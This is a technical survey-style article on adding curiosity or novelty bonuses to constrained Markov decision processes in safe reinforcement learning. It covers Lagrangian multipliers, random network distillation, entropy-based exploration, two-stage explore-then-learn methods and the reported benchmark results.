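# Curiosity bonuses in constrained Markov decision processes

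## Constrained decision problems and curiosity bonuses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to increase total reward. Where rewards are rare, an agent that tries actions at random may never find one, so designers often add a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for states or actions that are new, unpredictable or uncertain to the agent. Some actions are also dangerous, so designers assign a cost to harmful events and limit the total cost the agent may accumulate.

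The bonus and the limit can easily conflict, because an agent has no record of the cost of places it has never visited. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) plots a curiosity bonus over one episode of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus spiked when the character picked up an object, and also when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

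### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model for learning under a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a task reward r, a cost c and a cost budget d. Write J_r(π) for the total task reward that a policy π earns in an episode on average, and J_c(π) for its average total cost. The problem is then to

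maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Formal definitions usually discount later rewards and costs by a constant factor per step, while benchmarks tend to report plain sums. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for simulated robots. A robot incurs cost when it hits an obstacle, breaks a speed limit or puts down a leg it should keep in the air, and the budget is 25 per episode.

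The best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise, which is never necessary without the constraint. Suppose a delivery robot chooses once per episode between two corridors. The fast one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, and the slow one earns 4 at a cost of 10. Under a budget of 25, a robot that always makes the same choice has to take the slow corridor and earns 4. A robot that tosses a fair coin has an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 7, and no permitted policy does better. Randomisation can therefore be necessary with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues mention it in connection with several. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on stochastic approximation, gives the general rule that with L constraints the optimal policy randomises in up to L states.

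Randomising can be undesirable in practice. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best policy that never randomises is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, but the same paper gives an efficient algorithm for approximating that policy.

### The multiplier as a price

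Most practical methods fold the constraint into the objective. They maximise the Lagrangian

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem in which each step pays r − λc. The multiplier is thus a price per unit of cost. At a price of 0.1 the fast corridor is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the robot and the slow one 4 − 1 = 3, so it goes fast. At 0.3 the values are −2 and 1, and it goes slow. The two corridors tie at 0.2, and only there is tossing a coin as good as anything else. The same figure measures what the budget is worth: raising d from 25 to 26 lifts the best attainable reward from 7 to 7.2.

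Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training searches for it with the dual update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. Take λ = 0.1 and η = 0.005. The robot goes fast and the measured cost is 40, so λ rises by 0.005 × 15 to 0.175. At that price the robot still goes fast, and a further update brings λ to 0.25. Now the slow corridor is the better deal, the cost drops to 10, and λ falls back to 0.175. From here the multiplier alternates between the two values for ever, and the costs alternate between 40 and 10. They average exactly 25.

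Real policies change more gradually than this robot, but similar swings occur. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the constraint, and one that reacts too strongly makes it overcautious. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, tested PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with such a multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the cost limits, but the constant adjustment of λ caused fluctuations that stopped it from meeting them consistently.

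### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

The alternating robot satisfies its budget on average but exceeds it half the time. A CMDP permits this, and would also permit a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the hundredth. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that such lopsided costs are common because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a hazardous spot for the next few steps.

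Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter limits that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque on a robot's joint or a minimum distance between cars. They note that designers often enforce these limits with a separate mechanism that corrects unsafe actions before they take effect. A multiplier cannot replace such a mechanism. Bista points out that during training, the policy may violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

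Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, then ran the final policy for 128 episodes and called it safe if its average cost stayed below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the combinations of task and difficulty level, the highest share among seven constrained methods, compared with 12% for PPO without a constraint. It gave up reward to achieve this, and was the best safe method in only two of the 24 combinations. These percentages describe only the final policies. Tomilin and colleagues report the cost incurred during training separately, and a curiosity bonus is most likely to affect that cost, since the bonus is usually largest early in training, when λ may still be far from its proper value.

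### Reward critics and cost critics

Harm often occurs some time after the action that made it likely. A step towards a ledge, for example, incurs no safety cost until the agent falls. The agent therefore learns a critic, a function that estimates the total future reward or cost from a given state or action. Constrained learning usually uses two, a reward critic for task reward and a cost critic for safety cost.

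The policy update uses advantages estimated with the critics. The reward advantage A_r of an action is how much its expected future reward exceeds the average for that state under the current policy, and the cost advantage A_c is the same for cost. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian as computing the two separately and updating the policy on their combination, A_r − λA_c. Keeping them separate is useful because every dual update changes λ, which would make a single critic trained on r − λc out of date.

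Bista works through a case with a drone that provides network coverage, at λ = 4:

| Action | A_r | A_c | A_r − 4A_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the busy area at high power | 5.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Hover with moderate settings | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Fly to the charger | 0.7 | −0.5 | 2.7 |

Pricing the cost turns the ranking upside down. (Bista nevertheless marks hovering as the chosen action and keeps the charger as a fallback, so something besides the combined advantage decides the matter there.)

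The dual update adjusts the multiplier λ using the cost the agent has actually incurred, whereas the policy update relies on the cost critic's forecast. If the forecast is too low for some rarely visited state, the policy will lead the agent there, and λ can adjust only after the agent has incurred the cost.

### Two ways to pay for novelty

The simplest curiosity bonus is based on visit counts. After n visits to a state, the agent receives a bonus proportional to 1/√n for returning. With a scaling constant of 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The error of an average over n random samples shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus tracks how poorly the agent still knows the state. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a small number of states this bonus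 gives a near-optimal balance between exploring and exploiting, even when outcomes are very noisy.

Literal counting fails when the states are camera images, for example, because the agent rarely sees the same image twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count. A model assigns a probability to each observation, and the pseudo-count estimates the effective number of past sightings from how much that probability rises after one more sighting. The bonus is again proportional to the inverse square root of the pseudo-count.

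A count bonus fades on a known schedule, but slowly. Its total over n visits is roughly 2√n, or about 200 after ten thousand visits, and this total grows without limit even as the average per visit goes to zero. Novel observations are also not always informative. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a machine whose alarm will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or play with the display, which shows random digits and colours. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a count bonus on observations skips the inspection.

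Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, needs no counts. It uses two neural networks. One, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. The other, the predictor, trains on the observations that the agent collects and learns to reproduce the target's output for each. The bonus for an observation x is the squared error between the two,

b(x) = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖².

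The predictor's error, and therefore the bonus, is small on observations like those in its training data and large on unfamiliar ones. The target only needs to be a fixed function of the observation. If the task were instead to predict the next observation, an agent in front of a television showing static could collect the bonus indefinitely, since no amount of training makes static predictable.

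The RND bonus has no known decay schedule. How fast the prediction error falls depends on the architecture, the optimiser and how far training on one state carries over to its neighbours. Lobel and colleagues compared the RND bonus with true visit counts in a 42 by 42 grid world after 100,000 steps. The bonus scattered widely, and for often-visited cells it fell more steeply than 1/√n. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the bonus is uneven across states at the start of training and, by the end, no longer separates frequently visited states from less visited ones.

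Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks the expected RND error matches, up to a constant factor, the disagreement among many separately initialised networks trained on the same data, a common measure of uncertainty. In that idealised setting, a fully trained predictor makes no error on an observation in its data, whether the agent has met it once or a thousand times, whereas a 1/√n bonus shrinks gradually with the number of visits n.

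Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that some curiosity bonuses are not guaranteed to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, and that a persistent bonus can bias the final policy away from the best solution to the task. A designer can also shrink a bonus by lowering its weight during training.

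### The combined objective

Exploration methods commonly train on task reward plus β times the bonus, the form used in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). The factor β is the bonus weight. Writing J_b for the expected total bonus and adding the safety term gives

J_r + βJ_b − λ(J_c − d),

so that each step pays r + βb − λc. The designer chooses β, while λ moves with the measured cost.

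Details of the bonus that are harmless in a video game can matter in a CMDP. Burda and colleagues let the bonus stream continue past "game over", arguing that an agent whose future bonus stops at death would explore too timidly. In a CMDP, that choice removes one deterrent to fatal moves, so avoiding them depends more on the cost term. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns to keep its scale steady. This divisor shifts during training, so the reward for a given amount of novelty changes even when β is fixed.

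If the fast corridor earns a weighted bonus of 6 per episode, its value becomes 16 − 40λ, compared with 4 − 10λ for the slow one, and the λ at which the two tie doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The constraint can still hold if λ is free to rise that far, so a proven or imposed bound on the multiplier also affects how large β can be.

The right value of the multiplier λ changes with the bonus during training. As the bonus fades from 6 to zero, the break-even value of λ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If λ falls too slowly, the robot stays in the slow corridor longer than the budget requires. A sudden burst of novelty has the opposite effect and pushes cost above budget until λ catches up. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of lag even without a curiosity bonus, since a multiplier that reacts to violations can trail behind the policy when cost estimates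 arrive late.

It is also unclear whether cost estimates should carry a bonus. The agent knows as little about the cost of an unvisited state as about its reward, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an "intrinsic cost" because cost critics tend to underestimate. An adjustment could be optimistic, lowering cost estimates where data are scarce, which encourages exploration, or pessimistic, raising them there, which discourages it.

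## First view: add the bonus to the reward and let the multiplier restrain it

The simplest arrangement adds the weighted bonus to the task reward and leaves the constraint alone. The problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) + βJ_b(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The argument for this view is that the bonus doesn't affect the constraint. Whether a policy stays within budget depends only on its expected cost J_c, which doesn't include the bonus. Increasing β can change which permitted policy scores best, but it can't make an over-budget policy permissible. A correct solution therefore stays within budget whatever the bonus measures and however large it is.

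In the corridor robot example, suppose the fast corridor carries a weighted bonus of 600 per episode, sixty times its task reward. The best permitted policy is still to choose between the corridors with a fair coin, because any larger share of fast trips would push the expected cost above 25. The bonus changes only the value of λ at which the two corridors tie, raising it from 0.2 to 20.2, so λ must be free to rise that far.

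This approach is also easy to implement. In a method that already uses the standard Lagrangian, such as *SHAPO* (2026), adding curiosity only requires replacing r with r + βb. The dual update doesn't change, and the designer doesn't need a second constraint or a separate exploration phase.

### Three critics and one policy step

The shortest implementation adds the bonus to the reward and trains one reward critic on the sum. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) does this with RND and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a buffer of stored experience. The critic's training target includes the task reward plus a coefficient times the normalised RND error. The program recomputes that error for each batch drawn from the buffer, so a state that was new when stored earns only a small bonus if it has since become familiar.

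Burda and colleagues instead gave the bonus its own critic. Total return is the sum of the task and bonus returns, so a separate critic can estimate each, and adding the two estimates gives the value of a state. They needed separate critics because they counted future bonuses past "game over" but stopped counting task rewards there. Counting task rewards past that point too would have let an agent exploit the game by collecting a reward near the start, losing on purpose and repeating this forever.

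Separate critics also allow separate discount factors. A factor of 0.99 gives most weight to roughly the next 100 steps, and 0.999 to the next 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the factor for task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but also raising the factor for the bonus made it worse. When both streams ended with the episode, a single critic did slightly better than two. Burda and colleagues had expected a second critic to help even then, because the task reward is a fixed function while the bonus keeps changing. The extra critic is therefore worth having only when the streams need different treatment, such as different discount factors.

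In a CMDP they usually do. A budget per episode calls for a cost stream that ends with the episode, even if the bonus stream runs on. A separate bonus critic also stays valid when the designer lowers β, just as a separate cost critic does when λ changes. With three critics, the policy update uses the combined advantage

A = A_r + βA_b − λA_c,

where A_b is the bonus advantage, defined like the other two. Many programs rescale advantages to zero mean and unit variance before the update. They should rescale the sum and not its parts, because dividing A_c by its own spread would mean that λ no longer priced one unit of cost.

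Suppose β = 0.5 and λ = 4, and some action leads into a room the agent has never entered, with A_r = 1 and A_b = 6. If the cost critic estimates A_c at 1.2, the sum A_r + βA_b − λA_c is 1 + 3 − 4.8 = −0.8, and the update makes the action less likely. If the critic has no data on the room and estimates A_c at 0.2, the sum is 3.2 and the action becomes more likely. The multiplier can restrain the bonus only as well as the critic estimates cost, and the bonus rewards visits to the places where the critic has the least data.

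### SAC-Lagrangian: entropy beside a multiplier

The most common working case of an exploration term beside a multiplier is SAC-Lagrangian. Its exploration term is entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice of action is. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, set out the method in full. It trains a reward critic Q_r and a cost critic Q_c, and the policy maximises the average of

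Q_r − α log π − λQ_c,

where π is the probability of the chosen action and α is the entropy weight. Unlikely actions have a large −log π, so the middle term pays for randomness.

Both α and λ adapt during training. The designer sets a minimum entropy, and α rises when the policy's entropy is below that level and falls when it is above. A dual update adjusts λ. The exploration term is therefore controlled automatically, unlike a curiosity bonus with a fixed β. However, the safety control is weaker because SAC-Lagrangian updates λ from the cost critic's estimate, not from the cost measured in each episode. If the critic underestimates the cost, the error affects both λ and the policy.

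Yang, Simão and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks in the Safety Gym simulator, with ten random seeds each. In the two simpler tasks it learned safe policies, though it exceeded the budget early in training. In the hardest task, which had eight hazards that changed position every episode, it never learned a safe policy. Two adaptive weights can therefore work together, but they don't guarantee safety during training or at the end of it.

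Entropy is also a weaker incentive to explore than curiosity. It depends only on the current policy, not on where the agent has been, so an agent can act very randomly and still cover little ground. In the same study, an agent trained on entropy alone under a cost constraint was safe but stayed in a small area. A second agent, which also earned a reward for the distance it moved at each step, covered much more of the map in the two tasks with fixed hazards. This comes close to testing the first view, but the agents had no task reward for the bonus to compete with, and the second agent's bonus rewarded distance rather than novelty.

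*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) extends the same approach to groups of agents that learn together under constraints, using an entropy-based method. It argues that constrained agents typically give up performance for safety, and that better exploration can help them find joint behaviour that achieves both.

### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

A more recent method builds its bonus from the constraint itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that a multiplier reacts only after a violation. (This overstates the problem somewhat, since λ can stay positive for a while after cost falls below budget, as it did for the corridor robot.) Their method, PCPO, replaces the learned multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as cost approaches the budget. If g is the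 predicted cost minus the budget, the penalty is

−(1/τ) log(−g)

for g up to −1/τ², and a straight line beyond that point. The constant τ sets how sharply the penalty bends.

The slope of the penalty acts as a weight on cost, equal to 1/(τ|g|) on the curved part. At the default τ = 20, the weight is 0.005 when the policy is 10 units of cost below the limit and 0.5 when it is 0.1 below, and it never exceeds 20. The weight changes as soon as the predicted cost does, without waiting for a dual update.

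PCPO's bonus for an action grows with

|A_c| / ((1 − γ)|g|),

where γ is the discount factor. The bonus is therefore large for actions that strongly affect cost, and larger still when little of the budget remains. A gate switches it off when the policy is far from the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues intend the bonus to encourage behaviour that stays within the limit. Yet the formula takes the absolute value of A_c, so an action that sharply raises cost earns as much as one that sharply lowers it. The preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), adds that the bonus is active only when the policy is moving towards lower cost, but its formula contains no such condition.

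The weight on the bonus follows a rule:

η = ω G_max / (I_max + ε),

where G_max is the largest value of the main objective, I_max is the largest bonus, ω is a constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weighted bonus can therefore reach about ω times the main objective and no more. At ω = 0.1, for example, it tops out at a tenth. This spares the designer from guessing a weight in the units of each new task. The same quantity appears in their bound on how far the method's objective can sit above the best constrained reward. With one constraint the bound is 1/τ + ηI_max, so a heavier bonus loosens it directly.

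The experiments used four simulated robots with a speed limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues set each cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred, and trained every method with six seeds. The table compares PCPO with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses a learned multiplier, and with IPO, an older method with a logarithmic barrier but no bonus.

| Robot (cost limit) | PCPO: reward; cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward; cost | IPO: reward; cost |
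|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342; 239 ± 3 | 1,307; 259 ± 40 | 1,096; 247 ± 10 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572; 313 ± 18 | 2,785; 295 ± 61 | 3,138; 344 ± 8 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752; 449 ± 8 | 3,444; 467 ± 110 | 3,966; 505 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747; 432 ± 16 | 3,303; 515 ± 294 | 3,835; 476 ± 29 |

PCPO's average cost was under the limit on all four robots, and it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit. Its costs also varied far less between seeds than those of TRPO-Lagrangian. On another task, where a simulated robot circles inside a boundary, PCPO earned only slightly more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian (49.5 against 48.3). Its cost was 89, under the limit of 100, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was 102.

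It is hard to tell how much of this the bonus contributed. PCPO differs from TRPO-Lagrangian in its barrier as well as its bonus, and the preprint caps TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 2, which may have kept that method from enforcing the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained PCPO without the bonus, but they show the results only as learning curves. They report that performance held up across several values of ω. But they tuned another coefficient of the bonus separately for each setting, because its best value differed between tasks and even between seeds.

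PCPO's bonus rewards actions that the cost critic already predicts will matter. It is not a curiosity bonus, because nothing in it sends the agent towards states it has never seen. PCPO does show that an extra reward term can coexist with a tight cost limit when the multiplier reacts immediately and the term is scaled to the objective.

### RND with a safety controller

The clearest numbers on a real novelty bonus in a dangerous setting come from a system without a multiplier. In *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, Chen and Liu (2023) trained a simulated vehicle to cross a field of 50 moving obstacles. The vehicle received a reward for reaching the far side, a penalty for colliding and nothing otherwise.

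Their safety controller checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. It computes an index for each obstacle from the vehicle's distance to it and how fast that distance is changing. When the index indicates danger, the controller replaces the action with the closest available one that lowers the index fast enough. The controller needs a correct model of how the vehicle moves, as well as the obstacles' positions and velocities.

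| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 2.0% | 31.7% |
| With RND | 5.2% | 47.8% |
| With controller | 50.2% | 0.8% |
| With controller and RND | 71.4% | 1.4% |

Without the controller, the standard learner learned to wait at the starting edge, where the obstacles could not reach it. Adding the RND bonus led the vehicle to leave the edge, and collisions rose by half. With the controller, the same bonus raised the success rate by 21 percentage points and cut the training needed to reach a target score from 254 episodes to 23. The few remaining collisions happened mostly when obstacles surrounded the vehicle and no safe action existed.

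The second row bears on the first view because that agent received a fixed penalty for collisions. The penalty corresponds to a constant multiplier, and it was too small to outweigh the bonus. A learned λ would have risen in response, but only after collisions had occurred. Chen and Liu avoided this problem by correcting actions before the agent took them, which requires knowledge that many agents do not have.

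A direct test of the first view would train an agent on task reward plus a novelty bonus, use a learned multiplier to enforce the budget, and include a matching run without the bonus. None of the experiments above does all of this. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) combines RND with PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated driving task, but it treats novelty as a cost. Every run finished over budget. The novelty signal was so weak that it loosened the effective budget by at most 0.005 units of cost, so the overruns are little evidence about the effect of novelty as either a cost or a bonus. There is little direct evidence for the first view, and its support comes mostly from the argument about permitted policies.

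### Safe at the solution, not on the way there

That argument applies only at the end of a successful search. It doesn't rule out violations early in training, when the bonus is usually largest and λ is still too small to restrain it. Those violations may not matter to someone who trains only in simulation, but they are the main concern when a robot learns on real hardware.

The bonus can also draw the agent to danger late in training. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. A cost constraint could strengthen this effect, because the better λ keeps the agent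 away from hazards, the less experience it gathers there and the more slowly the bonus for going there fades.

A policy can stay within budget and still do the task poorly. Suppose the corridor robot has a third option, a dead end with no task reward, a cost of 40 and a weighted bonus of 12 that never fades. The dead end has the same cost as the fast corridor but scores 12 instead of 10, so it replaces the fast corridor in the best policy for the combined objective, which now splits trips evenly between the dead end and the slow corridor. The expected cost is still 25, but the expected task reward drops from 7 to 2. The multiplier doesn't stop the robot from using its safety budget to seek novelty, because λ responds only to cost.

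### Shrinking or adapting the weight

The usual response is to reduce β during training, which Caron and colleagues allow for in their general formula for the bonus. In the dead-end example, the weighted bonus only has to fall below 10 for the fast corridor to beat the dead end again and the best policy to return to a task reward of 7. The decay is hard to time, because the agent leaves rewards undiscovered if β falls too early and stays distracted for longer if it falls too late. Other methods remove the bias by placing a constraint on the bonus itself.

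A program can also learn the weight. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network that assigns each state its own weight on the bonus, between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that follows. The weight rises in regions where novelty tends to precede success and falls elsewhere. A second term in the training objective keeps all weights near 1 unless the data support a different value.

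They compared this with five fixed weights on five grid-world puzzles, using five seeds each. No fixed weight did well everywhere. The learned weight was best or close to it on four of the puzzles. They plot the weights for two puzzles with doors, where the weights had mostly fallen to the minimum of 0.1 by the end of training. The exception was a large empty room with a single goal, where almost every attempt earned no reward, so the network had no correlation to learn from and the weights barely moved. The method therefore helps least when task reward is almost absent, which is also when an agent depends most on curiosity.

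Nguyen and Nguyen included no safety costs, and their network uses only task reward. In a CMDP, it would give a high weight to a hazardous region that often leads to success, and the multiplier would have to offset that weight. Replacing task reward with r − λc in the correlation would be a natural remedy, but the weights would then change whenever λ did.

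## Second view: explore first under the safety budget, then learn the task

A designer can keep curiosity and the task apart by training in two stages. In the first stage, the agent ignores task reward and solves

maximise J_b(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

In the second stage, the agent drops the bonus and maximises J_r(π) under the same constraint, starting from what the first stage produced. This may be a model of the environment, a set of recorded transitions, or a policy that already moves around safely.

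The bonus can't distort the final policy, because it is removed before the agent learns the task. Under the first view, a dead end with a lasting bonus cut the corridor robot's task reward from 7 to 2. With two stages, the robot visits the dead end only in the first stage and earns 7 in the second. The designer also doesn't have to choose a bonus weight β. Doubling every bonus in the first stage doubles the value of λ that enforces the budget, but the best policy stays the same. And because the first stage involves no task, the agent can reuse its results for several later tasks, including ones the designer hasn't thought of yet.

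### Exploring only where return is possible

An early version of this idea defined safety differently. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can always get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a helicopter that has crashed. They therefore required that an agent recalled at a random moment be able to return to its starting point with probability at least δ. This fits the CMDP form if getting stranded has a cost of 1 and the budget is 1 − δ.

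The agent needs one return policy that works across the worlds it still considers possible. Suppose a valley has a single exit, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Entering is unsafe if the agent wouldn't know which way to go, even though an exit exists.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard, so their algorithm imposes a stricter one that is easier to check. It first finds the return policy with the best chance of getting home from each state, subtracting a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain. It then solves an ordinary CMDP, maximising the exploration bonus (plus any task reward) while keeping the cautious estimate of the chance of return at δ or above. The agent takes one step, updates its beliefs and solves both problems again. Since the penalty can overstate the danger, the agent may pass up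 places it could have visited safely.

In the main test, a simulated rover mapped a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars over 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured progress by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in map entropy |
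|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover mapped the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety constraint helped exploration here by keeping the rover able to move, but this benefit doesn't extend to costs that leave the agent free to continue, such as bumping into a vase. Even among the constrained rovers, those allowed more risk mapped more.

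### Constrained Entropy Maximization

Count and prediction bonuses shrink as the agent learns, so they don't define a fixed goal for the first stage. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) instead maximises the entropy of the states the agent visits. If ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, this entropy is −Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s). An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms scores log 4, or about 1.39, and one that divides it equally between two scores log 2, or about 0.69. Unlike the action entropy in SAC-Lagrangian, this measure depends on where the agent goes.

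When states are continuous, there are no shares of time to count. Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM) instead measures the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others. Short distances mean that the visits are crowded together, and the entropy estimate rises as they spread out. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for several episodes of T steps and records the states and costs.
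2. The dual update changes λ in proportion to the average total cost of those episodes minus d. This total is undiscounted, because real budgets such as battery charge don't shrink with time.
3. The policy takes gradient steps that raise the estimated entropy and lower λ times the discounted cost. CEM reweights the recorded states to estimate the entropy of the changed policy, and stops once the distribution of visited states has moved by a set amount.
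4. The agent discards the data and starts again.

The policy update uses discounted cost, while another step uses undiscounted cost, because total cost over a long episode varies so much that its gradient makes training unstable. Yang and Spaan proved that using discounted cost here leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the discounted excess over budget always rises with the undiscounted excess. When the episode length T is much longer than 1/(1 − γ), the discounted excess is roughly the undiscounted excess divided by T(1 − γ), which is 10 for 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The excess in the policy update is then a tenth as large, so λ settles at ten times its usual value.

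They tested CEM on five tasks with ten seeds each. In the simplest, an agent moved around a flat area with a hazard in the middle. The hardest, from Safety Gym, had a simulated car, moving obstacles and 56 numbers describing the state. A method that maximised state entropy without a constraint explored widely in every task but broke the cost limit. SAC-Lagrangian with no reward met the limit but explored poorly in three tasks. Only CEM both explored widely and ended within the limit.

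The comparison's fourth method was SAC-Lagrangian with a novelty bonus that grew with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. It bears on the first view because a learned multiplier had to restrain a novelty bonus, though there was no task reward. The method ended within the limit and generally explored more widely than SAC-Lagrangian alone, but it still explored poorly in the same three tasks. This suggests that a multiplier can keep a novelty-seeking agent within budget, but that the agent may explore too cautiously. The comparison isn't clean, because CEM and SAC-Lagrangian also differ in how they update the policy and reuse data.

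### Getting a single usable policy

An explorer trained with a multiplier can swing above and below the budget, as the corridor robot did. Its policies may then meet the budget on average over training while the final policy, which the designer wants to keep, exceeds it. Yang and Spaan's convergence result for CEM assumes that each policy update comes close to the best policy for the current λ. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) classifies CEM as a heuristic without a guarantee of global convergence.

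Their own method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), has no multiplier. It maximises

H − p · max(0, J_c − d)²,

where H is the entropy of the visited state-action pairs and p is a fixed penalty coefficient. PGP estimates from a batch of episodes how often each pair occurs, and turns the objective into a temporary reward for every step. Apart from a constant, that reward is

−log(frequency of the pair) − 2p · (excess cost) · c.

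Rare pairs therefore yield a high reward. The factor 2p times the excess plays the same role as λ, but it changes immediately with the measured cost and is zero when the policy is within budget.

The drawback is that the penalty acts only when cost exceeds the budget. The corridor robot requires a marginal penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost, so it settles 0.1 units over budget at p = 1 and 0.01 over at p = 10. A smaller tolerance requires a larger p, which slows learning. In a grid world, raising p from 0.005 to 100 increased the training needed from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000.

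Wolf and colleagues proved that, on average over the randomness of training, PGP's last policy comes within ε of the best permitted entropy and exceeds the constraint by at most ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes required grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a smooth relation between the policy's parameters and the visits it produces, and the existence of a finite multiplier that solves the problem. The guarantee covers only the last policy, so earlier policies may exceed the constraint by more than ε during training.

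In experiments, PGP was much steadier than a tuned method with a multiplier. Over the last 1,000 epochs in the grid world, PGP exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01 at 92% of checkpoints, compared with 51% for the other method. In a task where a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a marked stretch of track, the figures were 94% and 53% over the last 500 epochs. The proof doesn't apply to this second task because its states are continuous.

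### Passing the explorer to the task learner

An exploring policy can't simply become the task policy. Yang, Simão and colleagues, whose distance-seeking explorer appeared under the first view, tried this in their work on guided safe exploration. Agents that started from a pre-trained explorer were no safer on the new task than agents that started from scratch, and sometimes did worse, even though their pre-training had used the same kinds of observations as the new task.

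They trained a new policy instead, the student, and used as its guide an explorer that had never observed the goal. The student starts each episode. After the first step with a safety cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives an extra reward,

λ log π_guide(a),

for each action a, where π_guide(a) is the probability that the guide would have chosen it. Using the multiplier λ as the weight makes the student imitate the guide closely while it is unsafe, and less as it becomes safe and λ falls. Since much of the data comes from the guide's actions, the method reweights each step by how likely the student was to act the same way.

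The guide remains safe in the new task if the first stage has the same safety costs, the same dynamics wherever they affect those costs, and a budget no larger than the new one. In three navigation tasks, the method stayed within budget throughout the student's training. The only other method to do so relied on an expert that could already perform the task. The student failed to learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task when the guide collected all the data, and it exceeded the budget early in training when it collected all the data itself.

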